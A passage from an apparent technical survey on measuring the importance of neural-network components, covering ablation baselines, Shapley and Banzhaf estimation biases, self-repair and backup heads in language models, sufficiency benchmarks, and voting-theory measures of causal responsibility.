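| LLaMA2-7B | mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. A study using zero ablation would therefore rank the massive values as by far the most important, while a study using mean ablation would give them scores near zero. Both results would be valid. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it carries very little information about the text, but the later layers were trained with this nearly constant value in place and fail when it is set to zero.

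Massive activations do not always matter this much. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that zeroing the top four activations in ViT Tiny, a small image transformer, reduced accuracy from 71.88 to 59.38 per cent. Zero was the only replacement value tested, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from losing information and how much from giving the network an unfamiliar value.

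A mean also has to be taken over the right positions. In LLaMA2-13B, massive values occur only at the first word or word fragment, so an average over all positions would be much too small for that position. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) therefore computes separate means for starting and non-starting positions.

The dominant expert in Mixtral-8x7B, which produces extreme outputs and supports attention sinks, may mainly supply a constant. Sun and colleagues found massive values in Mixtral too, with the largest around 7,000. If the expert does mainly supply a constant, replacing its output with a position-specific mean should leave the model almost unharmed, and the expert's score would collapse. The highest-scored layers in the study by Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi were also near the input, where massive values first appear in LLaMA2, so part of their credit may have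 the same source. There is no direct evidence yet for either possibility.

Li and Janson describe two ways ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input that later components need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A score meant to measure lost information should include only deletion.

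Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated and the original model's outputs.

No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. A random replacement such as resampling gives an average of the losses for many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. In practice, Li and Janson start at the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. Some spoofing may remain, because every possible constant might be slightly misleading.

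One comparison of ablation methods used GPT-2 and sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. Optimal ablation therefore avoided roughly nine-tenths of the damage in a typical zero-ablation score.

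The shares would stay the same if every score shrank by the same factor, but the rankings suggest that the factors differ. Li and Janson's reference method takes each component's output from the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context intact. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Shah and colleagues found much less sensitivity in ResNet-18. Scores from halving the filters' activations closely resembled scores from zeroing them, and also predicted the effects of zeroing. But halving moves an activation in the same direction as zeroing, so a filter that supplies a constant would probably score highly under both.

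**Retraining.** Even when a component is replaced with the best constant, the other weights remain tuned to the original component. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares ablation with training a network that never had the component. On simulated genetic sequences, ablating the blocks that collect information from distant positions reduced accuracy by 35.1 percentage points. Networks trained without those blocks lost only 4.2 points, because they obtained much of the same context from their normalisation layers, which compute averages along the sequence. The ablation score is accurate for the trained network but exaggerates how necessary those blocks are for the task.

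The basic check is to repeat the scoring with missing components' outputs replaced by zero, a suitable mean and an optimised constant in turn. Optimised constants are hard to combine with Shapley or Banzhaf sampling, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing, and fitting new constants for every coalition would take far too much computation. A practical compromise is to fit one set of constants and reuse it, though these may not be the least damaging constants for each coalition.

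### Estimators and small scores

Estimation methods treat small scores in different ways, and only some of these raise the share of the largest ones.

| Procedure | Effect on small scores | Can it exaggerate concentration? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when accuracy is low | omits some contributions | yes |
| Search for the top k | leaves them imprecise | mainly through noise |
| L1-penalised regression | shrinks them or sets them to zero | yes |
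| Too few runs | leaves them imprecise | yes, if the same runs select and score the top components |
| Unpenalised regression with enough runs | neither | no |

Truncation can inflate a strong component's share of the scores. Suppose a strong component adds 80 points of accuracy and many weak ones together add 20, so the true Shapley shares are 80 and 20 per cent. Neuron Shapley stops removing components in an ordering once accuracy falls to 20 per cent, which happens when the strong component is removed. On average, half of the weak components are still present at that point and get no credit. The weak group's score therefore falls from 20 to 10 points, and the strong component's share rises to 89 per cent.

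In Inception-v3, the rule leaves up to 20 of the 74 points unassigned in each ordering. This matters little if the same filters would have received those points anyway, but the scores alone can't show whether they would. Lowering the threshold for a sample of orderings would test this by showing whether the shares change. In the example, Held and Yang's rule, which depends on the number of remaining heads and not on accuracy, would leave the strong component's share at 80 per cent.

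**Top-k search.** Ghorbani and Zou's search for the top 100 filters needs fewer model runs than plain sampling and doesn't systematically push small scores to zero. On SqueezeNet, its scores explained 97.5 per cent of the variance in the more precise scores from plain sampling. That agreement mostly reflects the large scores, which account for most of the variance.

The small scores are another matter. The researchers calculate each filter's margin of error as

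√(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

where t is the number of measurements and δ = 0.1 sets the confidence level. They ran the method on Inception-v3 for 3,000 orderings. Even if a filter's measurements did not vary at all, the second term would then be 0.23 percentage points, more than 50 times the average filter's score. Ghorbani and Zou point out that these bounds are pessimistic. Still, they cannot distinguish 17,000 scores of zero from 17,000 scores of 0.004 points, which would add up to almost all of the network's accuracy.

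LASSO adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When the components' on and off states are uncorrelated, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, λ, and sets it to zero if its absolute value was smaller than λ.

If one component has a true coefficient of 1 and 100 others each have a coefficient of 0.05, the first has 17 per cent of the total. With λ = 0.04, its coefficient falls to 0.96 and the others fall to 0.01, so its share rises to 49 per cent. With λ = 0.06, the other coefficients become zero and its share rises to 100 per cent.

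This can happen even when the model predicts well. The variance each component explains depends on the square of its coefficient, so the strong component in this example explains 80 per cent of the variance with only 17 per cent of the credit. An experimenter who chooses λ by how well the model predicts new runs could therefore lose most of the weak components' credit with only a modest loss of accuracy.

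ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues used on Llama's attention heads, also discards small terms. In tests on words and image patches, about 200 terms predicted as well as the full fit, but the discarded terms could still have had a sizeable combined effect. Refitting without a penalty fixes this when there are enough runs. For the unpenalised regression in *Kernel Banzhaf*, the number of runs needed grows only slightly faster than the number of components. The 5,000 runs for each group of 96 Llama heads would probably be enough.

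Sampling some coalition sizes more often than others does not by itself bias the estimates. The regression described in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) samples this way and still recovers the Shapley values.

Too few runs can make evenly spread scores look concentrated. Suppose 1,000 components each have a true share of 0.1 per cent, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The 20 highest estimates will be those with the largest positive errors, and they will average about 1.3 per cent each. The top 20 components will therefore appear to hold 26 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent.

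Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues saw a related effect on AlexNet. Their method slightly beat standard pruning at some network sizes when they scored the neurons on the final test data, but not when they used separate data. Researchers can check for such effects by choosing the top components with half of the runs and estimating their scores with the other half. Some published scores seem reasonably stable. When Shah and colleagues used a fifth as many runs on ResNet-18, the correlation with actual ablations fell only from 0.70 to 0.65.

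### What a top-20 list leaves out

Even exact scores can mislead if a paper shows only the largest ones. The next table uses invented scores for a network with 2,000 components, where the score of the component ranked r is proportional to 1/r^0.75. The scores fall smoothly, with no gap between important and unimportant components.

| Rank | Share of this component | Combined share down to this rank |
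|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.76% | 16.1% |
| 20 | 0.45% | 21.8% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 39.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 81.7% |

The top 20 components hold little more than a fifth of the total score, and it takes about 200 to reach half. A bar chart of the top 20 would still look like strong evidence of concentration, because the top component scores 178 times as much as the one ranked 1,000th, and all 20 score at least 18 times as much. Rescaling the scores so that the highest equals 1 would also hide the top component's share of the total, which is 4.3 per cent. A ranking without scores would not show whether the top 20 held a fifth of the total or 99 per cent.

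Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi's layer scores show the same pattern in real language models, with most of the total outside the top three layers.

With Shapley scores, an experimenter can easily calculate the combined score of the components outside the top 20, even when their individual scores are too noisy to report. It equals the difference in value between the intact and the fully ablated network, minus the sum of the top 20 scores. This works only if the estimator has not discarded credit through truncation or a penalty. Banzhaf values have no fixed total, so the experimenter has to estimate their sum separately. Negative scores also need their own total, because they can cancel positive ones and bring the combined score close to zero.

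### Signs of real concentration

If the network is concentrated, the same few components should hold most of the total even when the experimenter changes the scoring. This should be true at keep rates close to 1, under both accuracy and a graded metric, with a mean or optimised replacement, and in fresh runs without a penalty. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the others. For example, a component that supplies a massive constant would pass every check except the change of replacement value.

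The dominant expert in Mixtral passes some of these checks. Removing only that expert from the full model lowered accuracy by 16 points, so its importance does not depend on a low keep rate. Su, Li and colleagues found what appears to be the same expert by looking for extreme outputs, which makes an estimation error unlikely. The effect of a position-specific mean is still unknown.

For Inception-v3, mean ablation rules out zeroing as the cause of the high scores, but we still lack the top filters' share of the total. Truncation leaves roughly 54 points of accuracy to divide among the filters. Ghorbani and Zou's description of the values as "very sparse" would be convincing if the top 20 scores added up to most of those 54 points.

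## What ablation experiments show about a concentrated score

A network often keeps working when an experimenter removes any one of its components. This is usually compatible with an index that gives a few components most of the credit, because the experiment removes each component only from the full network, while the index averages the component's effect over many coalitions. The two results seem to conflict because researchers tend to read the first as a sign that many components share the work.

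*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) measures how well Geneformer, the model of gene activity, predicts the effects of 280 perturbations of human cells, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flattening the attention patterns of the five heads that best matched known gene regulation gave a score of 0.704, and flattening ten gave 0.703. Zeroing the feed-forward part of layer 15, or of layers 13 to 15, also gave 0.704. The paper calls this distributed redundancy, but the scores would look the same if those components took no part in the task.

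### The weight of a single ablation

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) worked out how a single ablation enters the Shapley value. In a random ordering of n components, component i comes last with probability 1/n, and only then does its marginal contribution equal its single-component ablation score. Let aₛ be i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of s other components. Then

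φᵢ = (a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ₋₁) / n,

and the ablation score is the last term, aₙ₋₁. In a model with 144 attention heads, this term has a weight of 0.7 per cent. In the raw Banzhaf value its weight is about one in 10⁴³.

Leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values if every component adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is working, because all of a component's terms are then equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values if any component contributes to some smaller coalition. Their own paper describes an additive game, in which each player contributes a constant amount to the total flow of attention. The two scores agree only when each component's last term equals the average of its other terms, and threshold units generally do not meet this condition.

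A component's Shapley value can exceed its ablation score by almost the whole output. Suppose the output is yes-or-no and removing component i from the intact network changes nothing. The last of the n terms in the Shapley average is then zero and the others are at most 1, so the Shapley value can be as high as (n − 1)/n. In the earlier example, the component that only a complete team of ten could replace reaches this limit with a Shapley value of 10/11, although all 11 ablation scores are zero. The ablation scores are also all zero in a majority vote among 101 equal inputs, where each input has about 1 per cent of the credit.

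A component can have a very high index without being either necessary or sufficient. Take a unit with one input of weight 49, 51 inputs of weight 1, and a quota of 50. The weak inputs can fire the unit without the strong one, and the strong one cannot fire it alone. In a random ordering, the strong input reaches the quota whenever between 1 and 49 weak inputs come before it. This happens in 49 of its 52 possible positions, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 94 per cent. The index is so high because, without the strong input, the unit cannot fire if any two weak inputs are missing.

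Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also consider two representations with identical roles, only one of which the network needs. They object to leave-one-out because it gives each a score of zero, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses almost the same game, with two identical models as players, to object to the Shapley value, because positive credit hides the fact that either model could be removed without loss. Each objection is fair for its own purpose, since deciding what to delete requires the score of zero and dividing credit requires the equal split.

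Single ablations are still useful for predicting the effect of small changes to an intact network. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* masks one attention head at a time and uses the scores to decide which weights to delete. The method beat a standard pruning technique in most tests when it deleted 10 to 20 per cent of the weights, but was less successful at 50 per cent. The paper attributes this to coarse scores for the feed-forward layers. Another possible reason is that a half-pruned network is very different from the intact one on which the scores were measured.

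### Dormant backups in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, an early language model, contains a well-documented example of a strong group of heads with backups. The task is again to name the recipient when one person gives something to another. Three "name-mover" heads write much of the signal for the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. The effect of removing the name movers and these backups together is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

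Gong and co-authors prove that scores taken from the intact network can miss such backups completely. They construct two components with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated, although one is irrelevant and the other takes over when a primary component fails. Any score based on those three measurements must rate the two equally.

To fix this, they measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They judge a ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. That chance was 94 per cent for their method, 67 per cent for the best intact-network method and 60 per cent for plain single ablation. When, as a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, it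 fell to about 40 per cent, so the method detects backups for the name movers in particular.

The method requires the experimenter to know the primary heads in advance, whereas Shapley and Banzhaf sampling do not, because some of their coalitions already lack those heads. But if an experimenter ablates each head with a probability of 5 per cent, all three name movers will be missing in only one run in 8,000. At 50 per cent, they are all missing in one run in eight, along with about half of the other heads. An experimenter who ablates few heads per run can therefore miss the backups almost as easily as one who ablates a single head at a time.

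### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and they measure it by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to the answer's score, or logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carried out the first systematic study. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then recorded the direct effect of every later layer.

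For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In some examples, an attention layer two layers further on contributed more after the ablation. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push down the leading answer, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way although it was trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause.

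In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B, a small open model, over a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not reduce the correct answer's logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair when ablated. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

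Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step rather than from any component. This step divides the accumulated output by its size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this restores 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues also traced some repair to neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This erasure is a different mechanism from backup. They describe a toy circuit for each, and both work as two-player games. In the erasure circuit, the second component cancels everything the first writes, while in the backup circuit it supplies the signal only when the first is missing. With a signal of size 1, the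 scores are as follows.

| Circuit | First component: single ablation | First component: Shapley | Second component: single ablation | Second component: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Backup | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first component has the same scores in both circuits, so an experimenter has to score the second one to tell them apart.

Newer evidence suggests that much apparent repair resembles erasure. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true. Instead of simply deleting the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, they varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons, from normal (+1) through zero to fully reversed (−1). They then measured how much each later neuron or similar unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted the line

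contribution = own part + γλ.

In 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed steadily with the signal. A backup that switches on after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise suddenly. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights, with a negative γ. They mostly opposed the main neurons, and removing the signal ended that opposition. The researchers had selected the units for their links to words about truth, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. But in GPT-2's name-moving circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test showed the same steady change, and all seven were counterweights.

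The amount of repair also depends on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the same kind of name task. In each, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the entire loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits reached the output as a loss. Part of the reason is that the largest model had less suppression of the correct name to release. Suppression equalled a twentieth of the normal margin there, compared with a quarter in the smallest model. The same direct contribution can therefore get a near-zero ablation score in one model and a substantial score in another.

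Models can also recover from damage to the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers in their prompts. The models often still predicted the right continuation. Ablating four, six or all eight heads in one layer hardly changed their accuracy, so the recovery did not depend on a particular group of heads within a layer. But this result is averaged over layers, so it could hide one layer that matters a lot. Garg and Beck treat this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it, because corrupting the prompt leaves the network intact.

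Self-repair makes a later component's output depend on which other components are present, so a backup's score includes work it does only when others are missing. An experimenter can remove this dependence by holding every remaining component at its normal output and keeping the final normalisation unchanged. The logit is then a plain sum, so a component adds the same amount whichever others are present, and its Shapley value, raw Banzhaf value and ablation score all equal its direct effect. For a logit, these scores differ only when components respond to one another or the normalisation changes.

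### Random removal, ranked removal and keep-only tests

Removing many components at once tests coalitions that single ablations don't. Suppose each component independently stays on with probability t, and let V(t) be the expected value of the resulting coalition. The slope of V at t is the sum of all the components' biased Banzhaf values at that probability. Random removal therefore measures the total credit, but not how it is divided among the components.

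Ranked removal ablates the highest-scored set K and measures what the rest can do. A keep-only test ablates everything except K. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express both results as fractions of normal performance:

kept = [v(K) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

left = [v(N \ K) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

They call the first test "faithfulness" and the second "completeness". A perfect set scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the same tests for input features "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness".

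The two results also determine the credit of K as a group. If K and the rest of the network are the only two players, the Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf value of K are the same, and as a share of normal performance they equal

½ × (kept + 1 − left).

A set that the network needs but that does nothing alone has kept = 0 and left = 0. A set with a perfect duplicate elsewhere has kept = 1 and left = 1. Both have a share of one half. A group score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study should report the results of both tests.

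A large loss after ranked removal does not show that the removed set is sufficient or that the other components contribute nothing. This is true of the top 20 filters of Inception-v3, and also of a more extreme case in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and zeroed three neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. The three are indispensable together, but the figures come from one order of removal, so they do not show whether the third would be indispensable on its own. The three neurons would probably not produce the answer without the rest of the model either.

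Ranked removal also needs to be compared with random removal. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that removing a few critical neurons made models that process images and text collapse, while removing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. This rules out the number of neurons as the cause, but it does not show that the critical neurons are specific to any one task. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a set of 24 components that recovered an effect 2.42 times as well as random components did, and warns that components needed for any fluent text could produce the same ratio.

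A better control tests a different task that the same components might support. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Ablating 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of attention heads switched 68 to 96 per cent of answers about the object's usual colour to the colour in the picture. The same ablation changed at most 7.5 per cent of answers about what the picture showed. Those heads are therefore needed to answer from stored knowledge but not to answer questions in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for the size of the disturbance by replacing a block's output with unrelated values of equal magnitude.

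Keep-only tests can reveal flaws in a ranking that otherwise looks reasonable. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The paper ranked the model's components by their individual effects, ablated all of them, and restored them from the top of the list. Performance did not improve as the first 50 were restored, and the model needed nearly all its components to work properly. A component may score high when removed alone only because many other components depend on it.

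Some sets pass both tests. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are", and found about 200 feed-forward neurons that came close to a perfect result on both. For this task, the score and the computation are both concentrated, at least among the feed-forward neurons, since attention heads were not players in that test.

### How benchmarks measure sufficiency

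A keep-only result depends on how many components the experimenter keeps, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), tests several sizes. It keeps the top 0.1 per cent of a model's parts as ranked by each attribution method, then the top 0.2 per cent, and so on up to the whole model. The fraction of performance kept is plotted against size. CPR is the area under this curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is better for finding components that help performance, and CMD is better for explaining everything the model does, including what hurts performance.

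As of September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the benchmark with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking by training on randomly chosen sizes, so that the top of the ranking works well at every size.

A set that matched the intact model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Higher scores occur when the kept set favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which could happen when the set leaves out components that work against that answer. A CPR of 5.6 therefore does not mean that the kept components are more than sufficient in any useful sense. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because the set eventually includes the whole model. Half of the area comes from sets containing more than 50 per cent of the model, so small sets have little effect on CPR. The researchers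 therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the kept set favours the right answer and gives sets containing 0.1 to 1 per cent of the model as much total weight as those containing 10 to 100 per cent.

CPR and CMD use a single ordering of the components, from best to worst, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orderings. Neither CPR nor CMD removes the top-ranked components from the intact model, so even a perfect result would not show whether the other components could do the same job.

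Many different sets of components may be sufficient for the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. The circuits contained different connections depending on whether the prompts used common or rare words, and they also varied between repeated runs on the same kind of prompt. Yet they largely worked on one another's prompts. The test must also keep only the chosen connections, because keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

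Researchers can look for a second sufficient set by removing the first and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and found no strong, compact replacement, but it notes that a backup spread over many more connections could still exist. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines circuit size as the size of the smallest tested set that recovers a target share of normal performance, and reports it for several targets of 85 per cent or more. It then removes possible substitutes to see whether apparently weak components become necessary.

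An experimenter can test every subset of a very small set of components. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) evaluates all 31 non-empty subsets of a model's five top-ranked heads. This gives the exact single-head effects, leave-one-out losses and Shapley values within that group, with the rest of the model unchanged.

### Reading the tests together

The next table lists the results to expect from four simple structures, assuming the output has a threshold and the ranking is correct.

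| Structure | Remove one component | Remove components at random | Remove the top-ranked together | Keep only the top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse majority | no loss | no loss until too few remain | same as random removal | fails unless the set is large |
| Strong component with weak substitutes | no loss | no loss until the total is too low | fails sooner than random removal | fails until enough weak ones join |
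| Bottleneck | one large loss | fails whenever the bottleneck is removed | fails at once | fails without enough supporting components |
| Redundant backups | no loss | survives heavy removal | no loss until the last backup goes | a very small set is enough |

Single ablations cannot distinguish three of the four structures, because they give the same result for each. The structures in the first two rows differ mainly in their response to ranked removal. In the unit with a quota of 51, one input of weight 20 and eighty of weight 1, removing the strong input and any 30 weak ones always stops the output. Removing 31 inputs at random stops it only 38 per cent of the time, when the strong input is among them. In a majority of equal inputs, ranked and random removal would have the same effect.

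The last row requires a ranking that includes the backups, which single-component scores don't provide. Removing only the three name movers from GPT-2 does little damage, as does removing a few members of a diffuse majority. The keep-only column distinguishes these cases because a redundant component, unlike a member of a majority, can produce the output alone.

Real networks can combine these structures. When a network's outputs are graded, the failures in the table become gradual losses, and the size at which performance starts to fall is more informative than a single pass or fail.

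## Power on average and credit for one output

A voting-power index averages over all the ways the other members might vote, so it does not measure how much a member contributed to passing a particular bill. The same distinction applies to neural networks, where we may want to know either how often an attention head could decide an answer or how much it contributed to a particular answer.

### High power and no part in the outcome

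In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) imagine a committee in which A has 35 votes, B has 20, and C, D and E have 15 each, with a quota of 51. A, B and C vote for a harmful proposal, and it passes. C has some power in this committee, because if the other four members tossed fair coins, C would be critical in 3 of the 16 cases. But C's vote contributed nothing to this result, because no group of yes voters needed C to reach the quota. A and B have 55 votes without C, while A and C together have only 50 and B and C only 35.

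If D had also voted yes, A, C and D would have had enough votes without B, and they would have needed C's vote. Braham and van Hees suggest that C may deserve blame anyway, because only luck kept C's vote from contributing.

The philosophers and voting theorists in this debate write about people, committees and firms, so applying their measures to neural networks is an extrapolation.

A backup component can be in C's position. In the toy backup circuit described earlier, the second component contributes nothing to the intact network's output. Yet its Shapley value is 1/2, because it would produce the output if the first component were missing. Holding every working component at its output from the intact network gives all the credit to the first component.

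Averaging over prompts can also hide the difference. A component that determines the output on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the other nine has the same average score as one that adds a tenth of the output every time, even though the two contribute different amounts on any given prompt.

### Counting sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees wanted to measure contributions to a single event that has already happened. Their argument has five steps:

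1. A cause is a condition on which the event depended, and raising the event's probability is not enough. In an example they take from the philosopher David Lewis, someone plants bombs on two aeroplanes and only one explodes. The other bomb made a headline about an airline bombing more likely, but it did not cause the headline.
2. An event can depend on an action that was neither necessary nor sufficient. Three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when any two could have done it. All three helped, although the rescue would have succeeded without any one of them and nobody could have managed it alone.
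3. A cause is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, all of which actually held. Legal theorists call this the NESS test. Any two walkers form such a set, so each walker belongs to two of them.
4. Within one set, this status is all or nothing. If A and B pass a bill together and both are needed, A's 35 votes are no more a cause than B's 20.
5. One action can be necessary in more sets than another. Its degree of contribution is the number of sufficient sets in which it is necessary, divided by the total of these numbers for all the actions.

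The result is the normalised Banzhaf index of a game whose players are the actions that people actually performed.

The third step leaves open whether every element of the set must be necessary. Lawyers usually require this, but Braham and van Hees reject the requirement because it can give the smallest share to a member who could pass a proposal alone. For example, a proposal passes if member 1 or at least three of the other four members vote for it, and all five vote yes. Under the stricter rule, member 1 belongs to one set and each of the others to three, so member 1 gets a share of 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13. Without the requirement, member 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

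They also generalise the index to agents who perform several actions. Three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed all the fish, so each firm's share is 1/3. If one firm takes over another's dumping, its share becomes 2/3. Where firms dump different amounts of the same toxin, Braham and van Hees divide the toxin into equal units and treat each unit as a separate action. A firm that dumps 2 litres gets 4/5 of the credit and one that dumps half a litre gets 1/5, although the 2 litres alone were more than enough to kill the fish.

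In a network, an input's share of power can depend heavily on how many actions it counts as. In the unit with one input of weight 20, eighty of weight 1 and a quota of 51, the strong input has a normalised Banzhaf share of 62 per cent if it counts as one action, but 20 per cent if it counts as twenty actions of weight 1. The method gives no obvious way to choose between these two counts for a neuron, which has a single output but can have a large weight.

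The method also excludes actions that hinder the outcome, such as pouring in an antidote. Many networks contain components that work against the final answer, so the index does not apply to them without changes.

### Five active inputs, three needed

The earlier unit with five equal inputs and a threshold of three is like the rescue of the jogger. When all five inputs are on, no single input is necessary, but each is a necessary member of six sets of three. Across the five inputs that makes 30 memberships, so each input's share is 6/30, or one fifth.

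The shares depend on which inputs are on. If only four are on, each gets a quarter and the fifth gets nothing. If only three are on, each gets a third. All five inputs have the same voting power in each of these cases, because power does not depend on which inputs are on.

### Amounts before shares

*A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) responds to an earlier draft of Braham and van Hees's paper. It accepts the NESS test but objects to starting with shares. Suppose three people unanimously pass a bill. Each has a third of the credit whether the rule requires two votes or all three, even though each could have stopped the bill alone only when all three votes are required. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that we should first measure each voter's contribution as an absolute amount, then calculate shares if we need them.

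For the absolute amount, they propose a measure by the sociologist James Coleman, the power to prevent action:

γᵢ = (number of winning coalitions in which i is critical) / (number of winning coalitions)

The measure counts only coalitions of people who actually voted yes. Including the other voters could make a voter who was not needed look more responsible than one who was needed. Each voter in the three-person example scores 1 under unanimity and 1/2 under majority rule.

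The next table applies several measures to a unit with five active inputs.

| Inputs needed | Effect of one input alone | Effect of removing one input | Braham–van Hees share | Raw Banzhaf value | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1 |

The share and the Shapley value are the same in every row. Only γ rises steadily as the output depends more on each input.

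In an ablation study, γ would be the fraction of working half-ablated networks that fail when component i is also removed. It equals the raw Banzhaf value divided by twice the probability that a half-ablated network still produces the output, so an experimenter can estimate γ and the raw value from the same runs. γ would be useful when most half-ablated networks fail. In the 101-input unit, raising the quota from 51 to 67 lowers each raw Banzhaf value from 0.080 to 0.0005 but raises γ from 0.080 to 0.34. The estimate of γ is no more precise, because it still depends on the few runs in which the unit fires. The ranking of components also stays the same, because every raw value is divided by the same number.

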